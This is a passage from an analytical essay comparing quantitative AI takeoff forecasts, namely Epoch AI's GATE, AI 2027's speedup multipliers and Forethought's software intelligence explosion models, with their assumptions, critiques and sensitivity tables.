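| 10% | 3.6 × 10^30 | 1.4 × 10^31 |
| 20% | 1.7 × 10^31 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 1.6 × 10^33 | 5.2 × 10^33 |
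| 100% | 3.2 × 10^36 | 10^36 |

The two columns aren't quite comparable. Davidson's column leaves out physical tasks, and Epoch AI measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms instead of 2020 algorithms, so the same number of FLOP is a higher requirement in GATE.

AI that can do a task still needs compute to run on. Replacing one worker for a year takes at least 10^15 FLOP for the easiest task, about 3 × 10^19 for a task in the middle, and 10^24 for the hardest. The model's supply in 2025, 10^28 FLOP a year, could run about 300 million AI workers on the middle task. If the largest training run is 100 times too small for that task, AI can still do it by thinking longer, but each AI worker then needs 10,000 times as much compute. The same supply would run only about 30,000 AI workers, so people would still do most of the work.

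The planner can instead train a bigger model, which reduces the compute needed to run hard tasks and lets AI do new ones. But chips used for training can't run AI workers at the same time.

GATE combines tasks in a CES function with an elasticity of about 0.61, so the tasks left to people limit output. By default, people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks immediately. Users can instead assume that nobody ever changes tasks. If AI does half of all tasks and its labor is unlimited, the economy's total labor input becomes 5.8 times larger when people can move, but only 2.9 times larger when they can't.

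### The predicted boom

When Epoch AI announced *GATE*, it reported that investment in compute might exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. In the model, even modest returns to research yield enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Economic growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its recent rate of about 3% a year, and the gains arrive over roughly a decade. Epoch AI had expected explosive growth but was surprised by how quickly it arose.

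GATE's near-term predictions are clearly wrong. With the default values, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, although major AI companies spent only about $200 billion in 2024. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* points out that world output in the model grows by 23% in 2027. The planner invests so heavily because they are certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task. Users can make the planner uncertain about this or have them undervalue research, but Epoch AI warns that these additions can make the simulation unstable.

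Epoch AI recommends treating GATE's results as qualitative, and expects the model's predictions to be poor near and after full automation. For example, the planner stops training AI once it can do every task. GATE therefore can't describe the later part of takeoff, when AI goes from matching people to far exceeding them.

### Research that runs on money

For takeoff, the most important difference from Davidson's model is that automation in GATE speeds up software research only by making the world richer, which leaves the planner more to spend on that research. The task share affects only the production of goods and services, whereas in Davidson's model AI researchers improve the software they run on.

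Epoch AI reasons that total spending covers both people and AI, since money can pay for either. But research should get cheaper as AI takes it over, and GATE leaves this effect out. At a given level of software efficiency, a billion dollars buys the same progress in the model whether AI can do 10% of tasks or 90%.

The exponent on spending is also low because it assumes that humans do the research. Epoch AI starts with an exponent of 0.4 for research labor, estimated from data on the chess program Stockfish. It then multiplies by about 0.35 because some of the extra spending goes into higher pay, so labor grows less than in proportion to spending. With the resulting exponent of 0.14, spending has to rise about 140-fold, from $5 billion to $700 billion a year, to double the pace of software progress. If AI did the research, a company could add researchers by running more copies, which would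 require more chips but wouldn't require competing for scarce people.

Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer Davidson's approach. They note that Epoch AI's choice leads to a less aggressive takeoff, although GATE's timelines are slightly shorter. The planner's enormous early spending probably explains the shorter timelines.

### The ceiling on software efficiency

Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider the 10,000x ceiling on software efficiency far too low. Davidson's default is 10^12.

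Epoch AI drew on three rough arguments. A theoretical minimum for the computation needed to recognize images suggests that a leading system used about ten billion times more than necessary. Comparing Davidson's training requirement for AGI with the computation a human brain performs over 30 years suggests room for a trillion-fold improvement. Finally, software became about 10,000 times more efficient in the decade after 2014, and Epoch AI thinks it more likely than not that software can do so again.

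The default is based on the last of these, which gives the lowest figure. But if a further 10,000-fold improvement is more likely than not, the best guess for the ceiling should be above 10,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland's objection is therefore convincing even on Epoch AI's own evidence. Epoch AI's documentation describes anything from 100 to 10^12 as plausible.

### Broad automation or research

GATE's emphasis on the wider economy fits a view that two of its creators, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, defended in early 2025 in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. US labor productivity has grown 1.9% a year since 1988, and they calculate that research and development accounts for about 0.4 percentage points of that. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. They conclude that AI able to do both kinds of work will earn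 most of its money outside research.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research before ordinary jobs. They looked at 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning is enough for only six. They expect that by the time AI can do the others, such as preparing tissue samples, it will have taken over many routine jobs.

Their third argument is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. They argue that if research labor and experiment compute were equally hard to substitute for each other, a software-only takeoff would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

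Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of AI's value may eventually come from uses other than research, but they expect research to unlock huge capabilities in a short time. They also think companies will automate AI research early because the incentives are strong, the data is easy to access, and the work is mostly cognitive.

A task's value to the world economy doesn't determine how much automating it speeds up AI. Epoch AI estimates that the world spent only about $5 billion on software research in 2025. Software research could therefore change completely while barely affecting total output. Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, which doesn't involve tasks like preparing tissue samples. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code while people still did most ordinary jobs.

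The argument about experiments is harder to answer, because it applies no matter how early AI takes over research. Erdil and Barnett concede that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity involved. As further evidence, they cite decades of better programming tools that had not dramatically accelerated research. That evidence is weaker now, since METR tentatively attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI.

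### How much of the slowdown comes from the task share

Davidson's model and GATE both start from a task share, but the values Epoch AI chose for it explain some of why takeoff is slower in GATE. Going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about 190,000 times more effective compute in GATE, compared with 10,000 times in Davidson's model. Judging by how Davidson's model responds to a wider compute gap, this might add about two years to takeoff.

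Making research depend on spending has a larger effect. The calculation below uses GATE's elasticity between tasks to compare two ways automation could affect software research. In the first, research receives a fixed fraction of world output, with the exponent of 0.14. In the second, AI does research tasks directly, with the exponent of 0.4 for research labor. Both assume unlimited AI labor and hold ordinary capital and software efficiency fixed. The multipliers are relative to a world where people do every task.

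| Share of tasks AI does | Total labor input | Software progress if research depends on spending | Software progress if AI does research directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8x | 1.05x | 1.3x |
| 50% | 5.8x | 1.2x | 2x |
| 90% | 345x | 1.7x | 10x |

When 90% of tasks are automated, the software progress multiplier is 1.7x or 10x, depending only on how the automated share enters research. The difference would be smaller if a shortage of experiment compute slowed the AI researchers, or if the planner devoted a growing fraction of output to research.

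The ceiling affects whether progress can keep accelerating. Suppose AI does all software research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research labor grows in proportion to S. With Epoch AI's exponents, the growth rate of S is then proportional to

S^0.08 × (1 − log S / log S_max).

With a ceiling of 10,000, this declines from the start, but with Davidson's ceiling of 10^12, it rises until software is about four million times more efficient. Letting AI do research directly would therefore make software progress in GATE faster, but progress wouldn't keep accelerating unless Epoch AI also raised the ceiling or assumed higher returns to research, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do. Under the lower ceiling, better software alone also can't raise automation from 20% to 100% of tasks, so physical computation has to grow by at least a factor of 19.

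Takeoff can be slow even without these two choices. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, automation directly affects the production of ideas as well as goods, but growth still accelerates only slowly because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below one.

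## AI 2027's takeoff forecast: speedups stated directly

The AI 2027 scenario, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence by December. In the accompanying takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path from automated coding to superintelligence into three gaps. The length of each gap is the time people would need to close it without AI, divided by the speedup from AI. The forecast contains no task share and no model of the economy.

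### What the multiplier compares

The speedup is the AI R&D progress multiplier defined earlier. A multiplier of 5 means that a company makes as much software progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it.

The company without AI can't use any model from after 2024 as a research assistant, but it can still use AI in what the forecast calls a "static role". For instance, it can generate training data with a model or run experiments on one. It can't let a model choose, write or supervise those experiments. To keep compute growth out of the comparison, neither version of the company may enlarge its biggest training run by more than 1%.

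The imaginary company has as many researchers as OpenBrain would have if recent hiring trends continued, whatever happens to the real workforce. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose this baseline because the multiplier would otherwise shoot up if a company dismissed the researchers AI had replaced, even though its AI hadn't changed. They admit that the definition is inelegant. Nobody can observe the multiplier directly, even from inside an AI company, because the comparison is with a workforce that doesn't exist.

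One advantage over a task share is that the multiplier counts every kind of help, including the assistance that Davidson's model misses.

### The four milestones

The forecast starts from a superhuman coder. A company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 of these agents per human researcher, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing what to try next.

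A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the best human researcher by twice the margin between the best and median researchers at the same company. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the margin in doublings. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the margin is two doublings, so the AI's work has to be four doublings above the best researcher's, or worth 16 times as much. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

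| Milestone | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone (80% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap at all |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 years (2.3 to 380) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000x | |

Unlike a task share, these definitions specify the amount of AI labor. Thirty times as many workers, each working thirty times as fast, do 900 times as much work, before counting any difference in skill. Kokotajlo and Lifland set the superhuman researcher's multiplier at 25, so they assume that most of this extra labor is wasted or has to wait for chips.

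### Why automated coding gives 5x

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a 100-fold speedup in coding. Under Amdahl's law, this would make research as a whole five times faster only if coding had taken up about 81% of the time. If coding had taken up half the time, research would be about twice as fast.

They get to 5x by a different route, asking how a company could use nearly free coding to get more out of its chips.

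| Effect of fast, cheap coding | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Concentrating compute on the most urgent project | 1.5x to 3x |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2x to 2x |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2x to 2x |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1x to 1.5x |
| Blind spots that all copies of the AI share | 0.8x to 1x |
| All of these together | 5.8x (3.4x to 10x) |

The largest effect comes from how companies divide up their chips. Suppose the most valuable project gets 20% of the compute. With all of it, the project might go only 1.5 times faster today, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding were almost instant, each experiment could start soon after the last one ended, and the project might go five times faster. Companies would also waste less compute, because AI could look for bugs before each run and watch experiments overnight, when often nobody is watching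 them now.

All of these ranges are guesses, and Kokotajlo and Lifland rounded the result down to 5. They left out any help the AI might give with choosing experiments, and including it would raise the figure. But the same method gave an implausibly high answer for the next milestone.

### Three estimates for the superhuman researcher

To get that answer, they multiplied the coder's 5x by seven more factors, such as stopping failed experiments earlier and better research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). The product was 417x, with a 90% range of 130x to 1,900x. They felt this was too high and gave it little weight.

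Some evidence suggests that multiplying factors exaggerates speedups. In a March 2024 survey, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates of the overall speedup averaged about 5x, but when they estimated the contributing factors one at a time, the products averaged about 14x. If the 5.8x for the superhuman coder is too high by the same proportion, the true figure is about 2x.

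The second method starts by assuming that everyone at OpenBrain works 30 times faster, with no extra chips. Each researcher then has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thought, so Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls to estimate how much a shortage of compute slows researchers down. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times as much compute would make research between 1.2 and 2 times faster. Six AI safety researchers on Slack gave a median of 1.18x. Only the Slack group estimated how fast they would work with 90% less compute. Their median answer was 60% of their current speed, but individual answers ranged from 20% to 100%.

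Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40%, because research at the leading companies depends more on compute. They then extended it from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one:

speed with 1/30 of the compute = 0.4^(log 30 / log 10)

AI 2027's takeoff forecast gives the result as 22%, and 30 times 22% is roughly 7x. The formula gives 26%, or nearly 8x, but this error matters little compared with the uncertainty in the 40%. Keeping the 60% from the poll would have given a speedup of 14x, and using the lowest answer, 20%, would have given less than 3x.

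This step implicitly assumes a Cobb-Douglas function with weights of 0.6 on labor and 0.4 on compute, so faster researchers can always partly make up for scarce chips. If labor and compute are stronger complements than that, what people imagine would happen after a tenfold cut in compute is weak evidence about a thirtyfold cut.

Three adjustments turn the 7x into an estimate for the superhuman researcher. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies the speedup by 3, which Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated by brainstorming what the extra workers could do. Making every worker as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5. They asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone matched the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25x, and they took the square root, 2.5x, because real companies already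 employ a mixture. The AIs' lack of diversity then cuts the total roughly in half. The result is 26x, with a 90% range of 8x to 139x.

The third method starts from the direct estimate of 5x given by the five people surveyed in March 2024. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled it because the question was about all AI progress, and they attribute about half of that progress to growing compute. They then multiplied by the same factor of 2.5 for skill, which gave 24x, with a 90% range of 5x to 112x.

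AI 2027's takeoff forecast describes the close agreement between its second and third methods as surprising, and settles on 25x. But both results include the factor of 2.5 from the same eight friends. Without it, each method gives about 10x. That agreement is still some evidence, but the ranges are so wide that the two methods could easily have agreed by chance.

The next milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher, depends even more on the eight friends' estimates. Their median estimate of the difference between a company of median researchers and a company of its best, from research taste alone, was 3.25x. A superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25x to 250x. For superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by roughly another 8. Both increases assume that better research taste keeps speeding up research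 well beyond the level of the best humans. They assume this because they see no sharp flattening near the top of the human range, where companies pay some researchers far more than others.

### How long people would need

For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that a superhuman coder can already do everything a superhuman researcher can. They give a 25% chance that it needs only new training environments, which people could build in 1 to 4 years. They give a 30% chance that training in those environments would take more compute than the company has, so researchers would first have to find more efficient algorithms. The remaining 30% covers scientific problems, such as how to learn from much less data. They allow 2 to 15 years for each of the last two cases.

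AI 2027's takeoff forecast calculates the second gap from diminishing returns, assuming that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI labor more valuable by a fixed factor. It measures research in years of human work at the 2025 pace. It supposes that OpenBrain will have accumulated ten such years when it can automate its median researcher, and that people would need five more to build an AI that matches its best one. Cumulative research would then have grown from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The gap to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large, so research has to grow by that factor twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years of human work.

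The five years is a guess with an 80% range of 1 to 25. If it were ten, research would first have to double from 10 to 20, and then double twice more to reach 80, which would take 60 years. Doubling the guess therefore triples the answer. (The five-year figure also implies much higher returns to research than Davidson estimated.)

For the last gap, AI 2027's takeoff forecast guesses that superintelligence is about one and a half more jumps of the size just described. The same formula gives about 80 years with the middle values, and the full simulation gives a median of 95 years.

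### From 118 years to ten months

The three gaps add up to 118 years of human work. To turn them into calendar time, let H be the time people alone would need for a gap, and let the multiplier be m1 at the start and m2 at the end. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier grow exponentially in between. When a fraction p of the work is done, it is

m1 × (m2/m1)^p.

Each small piece of work then takes its share of H divided by the current multiplier. Adding up all the pieces gives

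calendar time = (H/m1) × (1 − m1/m2) / ln(m2/m1).

For the first gap, H is 4 and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, so the time is 0.8 × 0.8 / 1.61, or about 0.40 years. The second gap takes 0.30 years. The third takes only 0.16, even though it would take humans alone the longest. The whole takeoff lasts about ten months.

In their own simulation, Kokotajlo and Lifland draw the human-only times at random and get median lengths of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years for the three gaps. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028. That wait is longer than the sum of the three medians because each gap has a small chance of being very long. In at least 10% of the runs, superintelligence doesn't arrive before 2100, although those runs don't account for any increase in chips.

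Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected slower progress. Four of them gave a median of 0.55 years for the first gap, and three gave a median of one year for the second.

The forecast depends heavily on the multiplier continuing to rise. If it stopped rising at 10x, the first gap would hardly change, but the second gap's 19 years would take 1.9 years and the third's 95 years would take 9.5. Takeoff would last almost twelve years instead of ten months.

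| Highest multiplier allowed | First gap | Second gap | Third gap | Total, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 100x | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| 25x | 0.40 | 0.76 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 10x | 0.48 | 1.9 | 9.5 | 11.9 |

By comparison, the 5x multiplier for automated coding has little effect on how long takeoff lasts. Cutting it to 2x lengthens the first gap from 0.40 to 0.73 years and leaves the others unchanged. It is the first multiplier that anyone could check, but because its effect is small, checking it would reveal little about the length of takeoff.

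The length of takeoff also depends on the human-only times. If people would need ten years instead of five to get from the median researcher to the best, the second and third gaps take almost a year each, and takeoff lasts about 2.3 years.

### Can better experiments get around Amdahl's law?

If AI can't speed up work that takes 10% of researchers' time, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 10x. Kokotajlo and Lifland answer this objection by arguing that the time spent on today's tasks doesn't limit the whole process. They imagine an AI that can't help implement experiments, which takes half of researchers' time, but is superb at choosing them. Suppose it chooses instantly, and each of its experiments is worth three that people would have chosen. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 50 and produces three times as much, so progress is six times faster, although Amdahl's law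 would allow only 2x.

The reply works for tasks that shrink when researchers need fewer experiments. It doesn't help with work that takes the same time however well researchers choose their experiments, such as collecting data from people, though Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI-generated data to replace much of that. If 10% of the work can't go faster, a 2,000x speedup also requires enough improvement in research taste to make experiments 200 times more valuable. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is room for at least a 1,000-fold improvement in choosing experiments, but nobody has observed anything close to that.

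Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, argues in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025) that a small amount of slow work would be enough to prevent a 2,000x speedup, which he describes as "pricing to perfection". He points out that AI research involves much more than experiments. People also clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and progress isn't simply the product of how well they do each. He also expects AI to be able to implement experiments long before it becomes good at choosing them.

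Greenblatt answered that the milestones already rule out such a bottleneck, because a superhuman researcher has to do the whole job of the best human researcher. Even if it were only as good as people at the hardest 1% of the work, it would do that work 30 times faster, so the limit on the overall speedup would be 3,000x rather than 100x. Greenblatt thinks compute is the serious constraint. A large number of brilliant mathematicians running at 1,000 times human speed would clearly make mathematics go much faster, and AI research differs mainly in needing chips.

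Newman accepted most of this in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. He withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would hold research back after each milestone and concluded instead that the milestones might take longer to reach. If a superhuman researcher has to be good at nearly everything, companies must build something close to a general superhuman AI without a superhuman researcher's help.

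Greenblatt's answer is correct given the definitions, but it moves the problem from the multiplier to the human-only time. The four years for the first gap must cover every awkward task in AI research, and Kokotajlo and Lifland never list those tasks. Lifland told Newman that he hadn't put much effort into deciding which activities count, because he expects research taste to carry over from one area to another. He was inclined to leave data collection out. Greenblatt thinks the multipliers are too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, and on balance he expects a slower takeoff.

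The AI 2027 scenario ends with a multiplier of about 2,500x. Newman's essay *When Decades Become Days* suggests that AI could reach this by choosing experiments that are ten times better, learning five times more from each, avoiding the bugs that ruin half of them, and using 25 times less compute per experiment. Newman thinks any one of these would be remarkable. He adds that such a pace leaves no time to learn from how people use the products. For example, Waymo's engineers discovered that their self-driving cars would honk at one another all night only after renting a parking lot in San Francisco.

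### An error in the companion model

The pseudonymous blogger titotal critiqued a different part of AI 2027, the model that predicts when the superhuman coder will arrive. That model also raises the AI speedup gradually from one value to another, and titotal showed that running it backward gives implausible results. An exponential curve that rises from 1.1x today to 5x would have been below 1x a few years ago, which would mean that AI was slowing researchers down at the time.

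In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), the AI 2027 team agreed that the code contained a bug and paid titotal $500. Fixing it delayed the superhuman coder by about nine months. With all the corrections that followed from titotal and another critic, plus a few of the team's own, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The team still defends publishing the model, on the grounds that the alternative was to rely on intuition alone. (The team's next model, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), puts full coding automation three to five years later than the original did, in large part because it expects smaller speedups along the way.)

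In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes a related mistake in the arrival model, which treated a 2x multiplier as doubling the previous pace of software progress. New ideas get harder to find, so the same multiplier produces less progress later. He thinks the takeoff forecast avoids this error because its human-only times are for people working on the same hard problems as the AI, at the same stage, so they already include the added difficulty before being divided by the multiplier.

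That defense holds only if the human-only times allow enough for harder problems. Kokotajlo and Lifland modeled diminishing returns explicitly for the second and third gaps but relied on intuition for the first. Lifland calls the human-only times the weakest part of the method, because it is hard to know even how to ask people about them. His median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence has since grown to two years, counting from a somewhat easier coding milestone, and he gives about a 20% chance that it takes more than ten years.

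### What a stated speedup conceals

Stating a multiplier directly avoids the conversion from task shares, but the number still depends on the assumptions behind that conversion. Someone who thinks that coding is a smaller part of research than Kokotajlo and Lifland believe, or that experiments are harder to shrink, can't change that assumption and rerun the forecast, and has to replace the 5x with another guess. The forecast also has no input for task shares, so they can't enter the news that AI writes 80% of a company's code.

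The forecast is hard to check because its central input, the speedup from AI, is an estimate that can be revised later, whereas benchmark scores from early 2025 stay fixed. In its 2026 review of the scenario, the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, estimated that AI was advancing at about 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. The speedup was further behind than the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of what the speedup was when the scenario began.

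The multipliers also depend on companies putting each new AI to full use as soon as it exists. The last gap takes only 58 days, so a two-month delay to reorganize teams or give the AI access to internal systems would last about as long as the gap. Software improvements also don't help until someone trains them into a model. In the scenario, OpenBrain mostly avoids this delay by continuing to train existing models instead of starting over. The AI Futures Project now simulates the training run explicitly, which makes its predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

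The most consequential assumption is that the multipliers and the human-only times can be estimated separately, even though both depend on how far apart the milestones are. If the best researchers are further ahead of the median than the eight friends thought, a superintelligent researcher's multiplier would be more than ten times the previous milestone's, but people would also need longer to build such a researcher. The simulation varies the human-only times but keeps every multiplier fixed, so the multiplier rises from 25x to 250x whether people would need two years to close the gap or almost four centuries.

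## Forethought's model of what follows full automation of AI research

A task share can't rise above 100%, but AI labor can keep growing after the share gets there. A company can run more copies of its AI researchers or make each one faster or better at research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could start with the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than today's models. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models write) a day, and a model produces roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The true number of researchers could be ten times lower or higher. After full automation, each improvement in efficiency would enlarge this workforce.

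Two 2025 papers from Forethought, a research group where Davidson now works, start from the full automation of AI research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson ask whether software progress would keep accelerating without any new chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden ask how fast it would go and where it would stop. They specify one speedup directly, for the moment when AI takes over all of AI research, and calculate every later speedup from r, the returns to software research, and from how much room software has left to improve. *AI 2027* instead gives a new multiplier at each milestone.

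### Why r above 1 means acceleration

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labor. The standard equation for software progress, which Chan and colleagues also use, is

dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β).

The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant.

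Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

A^(λ−β).

Doubling A therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ because the workforce is larger, and slows it by a factor of 2^β because the problems are harder. Progress accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1. If r is 1, the effects cancel and software keeps doubling at regular intervals.

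For example, suppose software efficiency doubles every eight months when people do the research, and full automation initially makes progress eight times faster. The first doubling then takes one month. Suppose also that λ is 0.5, so that research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers. Each doubling then takes about 6% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 9% more if r is 0.8.

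Davidson and Houlden assume that better software accounts for half of recent AI progress and growing compute for the other half. In this example, a year of overall progress at the recent pace therefore equals three doublings of software efficiency.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Software doublings in the first year | 19 | 8.5 |
| The same progress, in years at the old pace | 6.5 | 2.8 |
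| Time needed for ten years of progress | 15 months | 11.5 years |

With r at 0.8, progress slows from the start, but the initial speedup is so large that the first year still brings almost three years of progress. An r below 1 therefore rules out sustained acceleration but not a sudden burst. With r at 1.2, the doublings come so quickly that software would become infinitely good after about 18 months, so the model also needs a limit on how good software can get.

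The value of r alone doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, averages of estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by Ho and Whitfill (2025). This makes r about 1.4. Software efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months, as it does today, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, which is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work. With the same r and a λ of 0.5, the tenfold acceleration would take 44 months. The difference would matter less if research started with a large speedup, which their example leaves out.

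### How far software can go

Davidson and Houlden let r decline as software approaches its limits. They think these limits are 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the software that first automates AI research. In GATE, the limits are four factors of ten beyond 2025 software. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2x to 32x for the initial speedup, with a middle value of 8x, and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a middle value of 1.2.

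Davidson and Houlden simulate many combinations of these values and conclude that better software alone has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. These are years of total progress at the recent pace, so software also has to make up for the progress that used to come from larger training runs. They stress that the results depend heavily on guesswork.

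The limits help explain why the second probability is so much lower. In the example above, ten years of progress takes 30 doublings, or nine factors of ten. If software can improve by only six factors of ten, it can't deliver ten years of progress, however fast it improves. The limits can also end the acceleration long before software reaches them. If r fell in a straight line from 1.2 to zero as software improved by ten factors of ten, it would drop below 1 after fewer than two of them. Progress would slow from then on, though it would remain far faster than before automation for some time.

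### Why estimates of r disagree

Nobody has observed fully automated research, so estimates of r come from historical data. Researchers usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli, for example, divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by growth in research staff of 0.86 a year, both compounded continuously, and gets 1.07. He also collects earlier estimates.

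| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| AI efficiency and laboratory staff (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Eth and Davidson had earlier given a range of 1 to 4, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 2.

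Researchers disagree partly because they measure effort differently. Ho and Whitfill count the people who publish papers in a field, while Tadepalli uses staff numbers at AI companies. The estimate of r will be wrong if a count omits a neighboring field that contributes ideas and grows at a different rate.

Efficiency is even harder to measure. Tadepalli's preferred figure, growth of 1.17 a year, comes from the falling cost of running AI that reaches a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Another estimate he uses, only 0.09 a year, comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a gain in training efficiency of about 6,930x between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose value depends on the size of the training run, and only about 2.6x was independent of scale. If past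 software progress depended on growing compute, the historical r is too high for a takeoff in which compute stays fixed.

Efficiency gains may also fail to capture new capabilities. The figures in the table mostly measure how much more efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance. Greater efficiency allows more AI researchers of the same quality, but AI also becomes able to do things it couldn't do before. Chan and colleagues share Tadepalli's doubt that enough mediocre researchers could replace one genius. If they couldn't, better AI adds more to research than its efficiency gains reflect, and r is higher than these estimates.

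AI 2027's takeoff forecast includes this kind of improvement, which is one reason it implies a much higher r. In that forecast, going from the median researcher to the best takes 50% more cumulative research, or 0.58 doublings. The gain is worth 6.25x, or 3.25x from research taste alone, which is 2.6 or 1.7 doublings. Dividing by 0.58 gives an r of about 4.5 or 2.9. The implied value of about 4 therefore depends on guesses about how long people would need to improve AI's judgment and how much that judgment is worth, rather than on a competing measurement of software efficiency.

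Tadepalli instead models the returns to efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency determines how much AI labor a fixed stock of chips can supply, and capability determines how much of the research AI can do. In his model, both returns must exceed 1 for a software intelligence explosion. If capability lags, the tasks people still do limit the pace of research. If efficiency lags, the company only spreads the same limited AI labor over more tasks.

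His central estimate for efficiency returns is the 1.07 above. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. He estimates that each doubling of this length lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still required people. After removing the part due to growing compute, he gets capability returns of 3.45. But the inputs are so uncertain that both returns exceed 1 in only 49% of his simulations. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of them, and learning its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens.

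These results weaken the case for choosing a high r just because AI keeps gaining new abilities. They don't show what happens after full automation, because people always keep some tasks in Tadepalli's model. Tadepalli also treats an AI that chooses experiments better than any person only as more efficient. He leaves out experiment compute, which may be a tighter limit than either of the two he includes.

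### Can research labor replace experiment compute?

Millions of automated AI researchers would still share a fixed stock of chips for their experiments. Erdil and Barnett warned that this could soon stall software progress, based on the elasticity of about 0.7 in US manufacturing. Davidson responded to this argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

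He uses a CES function with equal weights on labor and compute. The table applies it to increasing amounts of research labor, with compute held at today's level.

| Research labor compared with today | Elasticity 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) | Elasticity 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | Elasticity 1 (ρ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.4x | 2.8x | 3.2x |
| 1,000x | 4.9x | 10x | 32x |
| 100,000x | 5.5x | 20x | 316x |
| Unlimited | 5.7x | 32x | No limit |

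The manufacturing value limits software progress to less than six times today's pace. Davidson finds any limit below 10x implausible. He argues that with unlimited brilliant researchers, a company could run much smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, and optimize every part of its software. A washing machine factory has no obvious equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so he expects the bottleneck in AI to be weaker than manufacturing data suggest.

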